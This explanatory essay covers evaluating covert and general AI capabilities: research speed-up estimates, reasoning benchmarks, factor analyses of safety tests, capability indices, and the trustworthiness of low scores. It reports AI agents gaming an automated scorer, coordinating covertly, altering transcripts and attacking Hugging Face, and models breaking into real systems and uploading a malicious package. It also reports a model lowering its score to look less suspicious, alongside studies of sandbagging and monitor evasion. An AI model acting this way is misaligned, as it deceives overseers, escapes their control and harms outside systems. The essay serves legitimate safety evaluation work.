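Survey answers are weak evidence about this quantity, because staff have to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI, which they never observe. METR tried to avoid this problem by looking at results. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October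 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

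METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. This is consistent with Anthropic's view in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, although the two organisations measured different things in different months.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

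Research speed-up also reflects a whole company, including its staff, its computers and all the models it uses, so it cannot be used to rank two models from different developers. It includes work in which people caught and corrected the models' mistakes, and a rogue agent would not have that help. Its main use in judging misalignment is to indicate how long other results will stay valid. If capabilities improve twice as fast as before, a conclusion that would have held for four months should be expected to hold for two.

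### Judgement where answers are hard to check

Long tasks with automatic scoring do not capture poor judgement, the weakness that METR found in agents. METR therefore added open-ended work for its November update. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

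A misaligned model would need this kind of judgement for sabotage. It would have to predict its overseers' response by reasoning alone, because it could not try a plan repeatedly to see what they noticed. Safety researchers face a similar difficulty when they forecast the risks of systems that do not yet exist, or decide what would count as evidence that a model is deceptive.

Redwood Research built a set of tests for such reasoning in collaboration with Anthropic. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe three benchmarks and combine them into a single score:

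index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

**LMCA** contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. A model rates how good each argument is and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of human experts, so scoring doesn't require knowing which position is correct. One researcher rated all but 16 of the arguments, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with one person's judgement. However, other researchers rated some of the same arguments and agreed with one another much more than with models.

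**ACCoRD** tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, the evaluator asks one copy of the model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of both A and B, and the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but consistency proves little by itself, because a model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy the constraint in this example.

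DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can accurately predict the model's behaviour, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. Both situations arise with AI systems, since developers can run a model many times before releasing it, and copies of a misaligned model might try to coordinate without communicating. Another 130 questions are about the model's attitudes to such decisions. The index excludes these, so it remains a measure of capability.

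On the index, 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect result on all three benchmarks. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers expect even an ideal model to score only about 85 on LMCA, which puts the practical ceiling at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that benchmark hardly separates leading models any more. The researchers loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about a year. A suite that uses the index should therefore keep the three scores separate.

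In a more practical test, models choose between research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were highly confident. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers in a different discussion pair, who preferred the same proposal 77% of the time.

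A model sees both proposals and gives the probability that each is the better one. Its score is the share of pairs in which it favours the proposal the researchers preferred, so guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, was close to chance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Models may give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question, which is a poor guide when both proposals answer the same question.

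With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can distinguish Fable 5 from the human researchers but cannot rank the models. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 pairs. The labels also come from cases where researchers agreed strongly. Many important research decisions are less clear-cut, and a model might do better or worse on them than on TASTE.

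A rising score on these tests could be good or bad for safety. Better judgement would make a misaligned model more dangerous, but Cooper and colleagues built their benchmarks because they want models to improve at it, so that AI can help with safety research before the risks grow too large. Poor judgement limits both the harm a model could plan and the help it could give. An assessor who relies on AI to review safety work therefore cannot simply be reassured by a low score, because the reviewing model may share the same weakness.

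## What comparisons across many models show

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so results as uneven as Claude Opus 5's on the Conceptual Reasoning Index and TASTE are less common than one might expect. If this also held for opaque reasoning, secret keeping and the other abilities, an assessor could use one general capability score and skip the specialised tests. Researchers can check this by giving many tests to many models and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

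### Principal components

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the components account for all the variation.

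Here are invented scores for five models:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Secret keeping | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −1.1 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | −1.9 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 30 | 1.1 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 60 | 1.9 |

Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, and secret keeping correlates with each of them at 0.3. In rescaled scores, the first component is

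0.65 × mathematics + 0.65 × coding + 0.40 × secret keeping.

The first component has a variance of 1.98. Each of the three rescaled columns has a variance of 1, so this is 66% of the total. That figure is an average over the columns. The component accounts for 84% of the variance in mathematics and in coding but only 31% in secret keeping, so one number would not summarize all three well. A first component can account for most of the total variance but little of the variance in an unusual test, particularly when most of the other tests are similar.

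### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately, using 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models.

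The second figure follows almost entirely from the average correlation. If every pair of n benchmarks correlates at r, the first component's share of the variance is [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models, which gives 70%. One underlying ability could produce this pattern, but so could larger training budgets that improve many separate abilities at once.

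Ren and colleagues then used each model's position on the first component as its capability score, and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, arranged so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 0.89 |
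| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore train a bigger model, watch its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. Scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave did not, though Ren and colleagues warned against assuming that this distinction always holds. The correlation can also depend on the scoring rule. For calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy,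 one common measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and another at 0.20.

The negative correlations are also informative. More capable chat models echoed their users more, so general capability would have helped to predict which models were more sycophantic.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its chat models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. That wide range also makes the correlations stronger than they would be among leading models. If a test correlates with capability at 0.8 across the full range, the same trend line and scatter would give a correlation of only 0.32 among models whose capability varies a quarter as much. Sampling error is also large. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from roughly 0 to 0.7.

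### What a test adds to general capability

A high correlation with capability is a fault in a benchmark meant to show progress on safety, because the score will rise even if nobody does any safety work. A test of secret keeping, however, is meant to measure an ability. Some correlation is expected because more capable models should be better at most things, so the question is how much the test adds to general measures of capability. A low correlation would not disqualify the test either. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, argues for a portfolio of measures and points out that evaluations of dangerous capability matter for policy even when they don't follow general averages.

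Residuals give a way to measure what a test adds. If model m scores sₘ on the test and has general capability gₘ, the residual is

eₘ = sₘ − (α + βgₘ),

where α + βg is the straight line that best predicts the test score from general capability. In the invented table, let g be the average of mathematics and coding. The best line for secret keeping is then 26.7 + g/3. Models D and E both have g = 55, so the line predicts 45 for each. D actually scored 30 and E scored 60, which gives them residuals of −15 and +15. An assessor who knew only their general capability would treat them as equals, although E kept secrets twice as well.

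General capability explains only 10% of the variance in secret keeping here. The first component explained 31% because secret keeping was one of the scores used to compute it. An evaluator should therefore leave a test out of the index before calculating its residuals.

Large residuals do occur. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought was several times what its general ability suggested, and chat models scored well above equally knowledgeable base models on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

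Part of any residual is noise. Suppose general capability accounts for 64% of the variance in a test's scores (a correlation of 0.8), and repeated runs show that another 10% is noise. The remaining 26% reflects whatever the test measures beyond general capability. With a correlation of 0.9, only 9% would remain, and an evaluator might drop the test from a suite.

A residual also shouldn't replace the score itself. A very capable model with an average residual may keep secrets better than a weak model with a high one, and how well a model actually keeps secrets determines what an audit would miss.

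### Item response theory

Principal component analysis treats each benchmark as a single score. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with individual questions. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model m passes question j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)]).

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. On a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, they would pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so the question would separate them much less.

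METR's time horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the models' own answers.

The method also measures how much a question contributes to estimating a model's ability. This Fisher information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For a question with a discrimination of 2, it is 1.0 when the model has an even chance of passing and about 0.08 when the model passes 98% of the time. About 13 questions from a nearly saturated benchmark thus provide as much information as one well-matched question. An adaptive test therefore chooses each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. Models that answer different questions can still be scored on the same scale.

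### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two senior authors from UK AISI, applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Most of the benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others check whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, how it handles potentially harmful health questions, and whether its answers are true.

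The researchers first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. This method, which is related to principal component analysis, looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

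The groupings did not always match the benchmarks' labels. Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal, grouped with TruthfulQA. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, was at the opposite end of the strictness factor from the refusal tests and correlated with two of them at about −0.7. A model can raise its scores on the refusal tests by refusing indiscriminately, and averaging such tests together hides the drop in its other scores.

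The finding that there are three factors is less certain than the finding that there is more than one. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they could not cleanly decide between two and three.

The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01). This would fit the Safetywashing result if truthfulness mostly follows general capability and refusal mostly reflects how developers choose to train their models. But the newer study included no capability benchmarks and scored TruthfulQA differently, so it is only a loose check on the older one. It also doesn't show whether covert abilities vary separately from general capability, because its benchmarks mostly measure how models tend to respond to requests.

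About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate scores on several single benchmarks, 97–99% fewer than the full benchmarks contain. Much of that reduction would have been possible with randomly chosen questions, but adaptive choice still helped. With ten questions, it lowered the error by 18–34% on three benchmarks. With 50 questions, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over the whole suite, 25 adaptive questions were as accurate as about 55 random ones.

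Such savings would be more useful in tests of covert ability, where a single task can require a long agent run. But the evaluator must first run the full set on enough models to learn which tasks are informative. Even with well over 100 models, these estimates were fragile. When the researchers split the models into halves, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench questions in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. Tests of covert ability have scores for only a handful of models, so evaluators could easily pick tasks that looked informative by chance.

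### Common scales for general capability

To calculate a residual, an evaluator needs a measure of general capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one of the best known, and combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They use the same curve as item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

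score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b(C_m − D_b)]).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences between values are meaningful. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

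The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible combinations were missing. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, but the researchers' method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them through shared benchmarks.

A single number for general capability explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). General capability may therefore track long autonomous work more closely than any other ability on assessors' lists, at least across models of widely different strength.

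The residuals varied by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on much the same data and found a second component, which he named "Claudiness", that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues take such patterns as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

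A capability index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would roughly double its weight, and Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which was built from a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning may have improved performance less under those conditions, though the fourth measure also had little early data.

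Errors in the index carry over into the residuals. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a test score normally rises by two points for each point on the index, an index error of three points shifts the residual by six. The errors also vary in size between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar capability estimate to track AI prices, describes its measurement error as "far from uniform".

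### Training loss as an alternative

Pretraining loss is the logarithm of a base model's perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared measure of general progress and suggested that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

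Loss has an obvious attraction here, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exams and doesn't saturate in the way they do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

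| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

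Kaplan also objected to the incentives that a limit on loss would create. Developers could alter their loss figures by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. The limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

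Comparing loss between different companies' models is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem and wrote that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan accepts that only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable, not their levels.

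Anthropic's index has a similar limitation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the index's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones because it includes internal benchmarks.

The choice of capability measure can reverse a conclusion about residuals. If o3 kept secrets better than GPT-4o, an evaluator who controlled for loss would treat the models as equally capable and find an unexplained difference. An evaluator who controlled for the index might find that the 22-point gap between the models predicted the difference. The index is the better control for most agent tasks because they depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Loss could be better for opaque reasoning because OpenAI found a link between base-model perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought.

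Anthropic proposes combining several measures. According to oaoage, these include overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect its general index to replace a measure of evasion.

### Too few models, and too closely related

These methods treat each model as a separate observation, but many of the models are closely related. In the psychometric study, 100 of the 192 models came from five developers, including 36 from Alibaba. The list includes several sizes and dated versions of the same model, and some companies' models are further-trained versions of Meta's Llama. Two entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

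Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. Suppose 134 models fall into families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.5. A standard correction divides 134 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 24 independent models. For a correlation of 0.5 measured across all 134 models, the 95% confidence interval then widens from 0.36–0.62 to 0.12–0.75. An evaluator can test how much this matters by removing one developer's models at a time and checking whether the same factors appear.

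Unrelated companies also train on much of the same public text and tend to improve many skills in each new generation of models. This can make abilities rise together across models even if they don't depend on one another. Training can also make abilities look more separate than they are, since a component such as Claudiness may reflect one company's training priorities more than a natural division between abilities.

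Too few models have been tested on covert abilities for a factor analysis to reveal anything. Anthropic's April 2026 table of very rare actions covered three models. Two components account for all the variation among any three models, however many tests they take, so an analysis of those three would find at most two "abilities", even if there were more. A useful analysis would need dozens of models from different developers to take the same tests of opaque reasoning, secret keeping and timing, with the same prompts and monitors.

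Even then, a pattern among past models might not hold for the next one. For example, someone fitting a line to the chain-of-thought control scores of OpenAI's earlier models would have had no data near the level that GPT-6 Astra reached.

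## Whether low scores can be trusted

A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because the testers failed to bring it out, or because the model held back on purpose. Only the first cause is reassuring, but comparisons between models take the scores at face value and so don't distinguish among the three. The distinction matters most for covert capabilities, because a misaligned model that had them would have a reason to fail the tests for them.

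Evaluators can check a low score by trying to raise it, looking for suspicious patterns across tests and model generations, or comparing it with what models have done outside the benchmark.

### Attempts to raise the scores

The easiest form of elicitation is better prompting. Anthropic searched for prompts that would raise Mythos Preview's rate of undetected success in SHADE-Arena, the test that pairs an ordinary task with a harmful one, but the best prompts made no significant difference.

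A model that objects to sabotage may do it badly without saying so, which would look like inability. Anthropic also tested a version of the model trained to refuse fewer harmful requests. This version attempted the harmful tasks no more often than the standard model and was slightly worse at completing them unnoticed.

Ordinary reluctance therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores. Strategic sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that wanted to look harmless would have a motive to fail even if it was willing to do the tasks. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility. It had not trained Mythos Preview on the tasks themselves, and it thought the model could probably tell they were tests.

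Another Anthropic experiment shows how much the amount of effort can matter. To test how robust its monitoring of training was, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating to make them harder to detect. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but for every kind of cheating they stayed above the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and feedback from the monitor, the rates for about 40% of the kinds tested fell below that level. Anthropic considers the version with feedback unrealistically hard on the monitor. Even so, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have badly underestimated what the model could do with more attempts and feedback.

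### What training can and cannot recover

Training is a stronger form of elicitation than prompting, because a model that is failing on purpose can ignore a prompt. Researchers have tested this on models they had trained to hide an ability, so they knew the ability was there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password.

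In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the underperformers. The second team could not do so reliably, and prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration recovered it in every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not underperforming, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

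These results are encouraging for tests with a correct answer. Showing a model a solved maths problem tells it what kind of answer the tester wants, but it still has to solve the next problem itself. Secret keeping is different, because showing a model how to keep a secret may teach it the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Anthropic rejected the obvious method of rewarding the model whenever a monitor that reads its chain of thought fails to notice the side task, because it expected this training to produce unrealistically good performance. A high score would show what the model could learn from the training, but an assessor wants to know what the released model can already do. This objection applies only to high scores. If a model still could not keep secrets after such training, that would be strong evidence that it lacks the ability, so the experiment could still be worth running.

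Anthropic thinks the fine-tuning described earlier, which trains a secret into a copy of the model, would be informative. It would also help address sandbagging, because the copy would have little reason to think anyone was testing it.

Training can also show that a score of zero reflects unwillingness rather than inability. Anthropic (2026) built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with deliberately easy steps so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried it out in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), so ordinary Opus 4.8 most likely scored zero because it was unwilling to attack.

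### Smooth trends and an odd reversal

Sandbagging is more plausible on some tests than on others. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely on maths problems, because the consequences of a high or low score aren't obvious to the model. On a hidden-task test, however, a model can easily work out that getting caught would make it look safer.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its general capabilities, since the company would then use it less widely, giving it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed, arguing that a model might want to hide how capable it was from its developers, or to mislead them about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also argued that its efforts to make Opus 4 more reliable would make sandbagging difficult. METR replied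 that this training might have covered only short tasks, leaving a model free to underperform on long ones.

Anthropic relied partly on the trend across model generations to judge whether Mythos Preview's low scores could be trusted. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors on the hidden-task tests, by a plausible amount. Anthropic did not think it could fake that result, because it would have had to know roughly what earlier models scored and aim slightly higher, without writing anything about doing so.

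This argument may weaken with time. Anthropic publishes many of these scores, so a later model may have seen them in training. Anthropic also notes, as a limitation of its August 2026 report, that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. If they can, a smooth trend is a less reliable sign that a model tried its best.

Claude Opus 4.6 outscored Mythos Preview on the password and rare-action tests, although Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall. Anthropic called this surprising, but found a specific weakness behind each result. In the password test, Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.5, fell short mainly when the investigator had written the start of its reply. In the rare-action test, it hesitated to follow its own method. Anthropic thought that if the model had been failing deliberately, its failures would have been less specific and the transcripts would have contained some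 reasoning about it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Anthropic's explanation matters. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging. If a smooth trend would appear 80% of the time when the model tries its best and 40% of the time when it sandbags, seeing one lowers that chance to 2.6%. Suppose also that a reversal like the one with Opus 4.6 would appear 20% of the time when the model tries its best and 40% of the time when it sandbags. Seeing both patterns then brings the chance back to 5%. But if Anthropic's explanation justifies raising that 20% to 35%, the final figure is only 2.9%.

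In one transcript from Anthropic's dedicated sandbagging tests, Mythos Preview was taking a test of AI research ability and had several submissions that were unfairly good. It deliberately chose one with a lower score to look less suspicious. This is much simpler than adjusting results across several tests to fit a trend, and the model seems to have been hiding an unfair advantage rather than trying to look weak. But the model still lowered its score because of how the score would look, which is the basic idea behind sandbagging. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, though less confident than for earlier models.

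### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Much of Anthropic's case against sandbagging depends on finding no reasoning about it in the transcripts. METR's 2025 review questioned this kind of inference. METR mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but it pointed out that some misaligned reasoning may be simple. A model might recognise a test, or favour an unwanted goal, without writing about it. Training could encourage this if it penalised the model for what it wrote. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

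METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited. That reason was weaker for Opus 4.6. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) gives METR's position as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

METR argued that Anthropic's evidence gave only a weak upper limit on how well the model could obscure its reasoning, because Anthropic had not used reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to elicit that ability. In METR's own preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 and other recent models sometimes seemed able to evade monitoring competently with reasoning turned off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6, but expected it to succeed too. It also doubted that maths, Anthropic's main example, was among the subjects where hidden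 reasoning would help a model most. Hidden reasoning might help more when a model is deciding whether to cheat.

Scores can also be wrong because the experiments were flawed. Anthropic had described one SHADE-Arena result for Opus 4.6 as an approximate upper bound, and METR thought further training could raise it. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR less worried about SHADE-Arena, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

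METR found that Anthropic's upper limit on the model's general autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have pressured them. Even without such pressure, an opinion survey is a poor substitute for a difficult test that the model fails.

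METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, so its verdict depended partly on evidence from outside the tests.

In a review for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They call the review "relatively lightweight". They had only the report to work from, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not test whether stronger elicitation would raise the scores. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. METR expects different terms for future reviews. An assessor should treat this one as a check on Anthropic's reasoning, not as a new measurement of covert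 ability.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed about ability

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

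The agents were good at dividing up the work. During its active periods, one agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. METR found that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone. Hidden-task tests, which set one model against a monitor, would not detect this ability.

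The agents were much better at organising themselves than at judging their situation. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the answers they needed. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the answers, so they spent days on an elaborate effort to get round this, which included the attack on Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

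Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, in which models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. The models showed persistence but no coordination.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | one in each of seven runs |
| Duration | several days | about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run |
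| Coordination | shared projects, with agents assigning work to one another | none |
| Concealment | small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated | no attempts found |

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 continued despite several setbacks until it had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package.

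Rein (2026) writes in the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents left ample evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other records. In a separate case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

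This supports the claim that covert abilities are weak, but less strongly than it may seem. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal anything in the four incidents, so the evidence they left does not show that an attempt would have failed. The OpenAI incident is more informative, because agents tried to alter their own transcripts and managed it only in small ways. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer and may have made little effort to hide from the people who later investigated.

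The incidents also weaken the assumption that a developer can learn what a model is thinking by reading its chain of thought. In July, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning largely at face value and concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later decided that the written reasoning was biased towards a convenient conclusion, and that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs from that alone. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

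A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the records of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed it only what had happened. In SHADE-Arena, monitors usually do better when they can read the reasoning. So even if few attempts succeed undetected on that test, the same monitor might not catch a model whose reasoning is misleading for some other reason.

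### Why incidents are a biased sample

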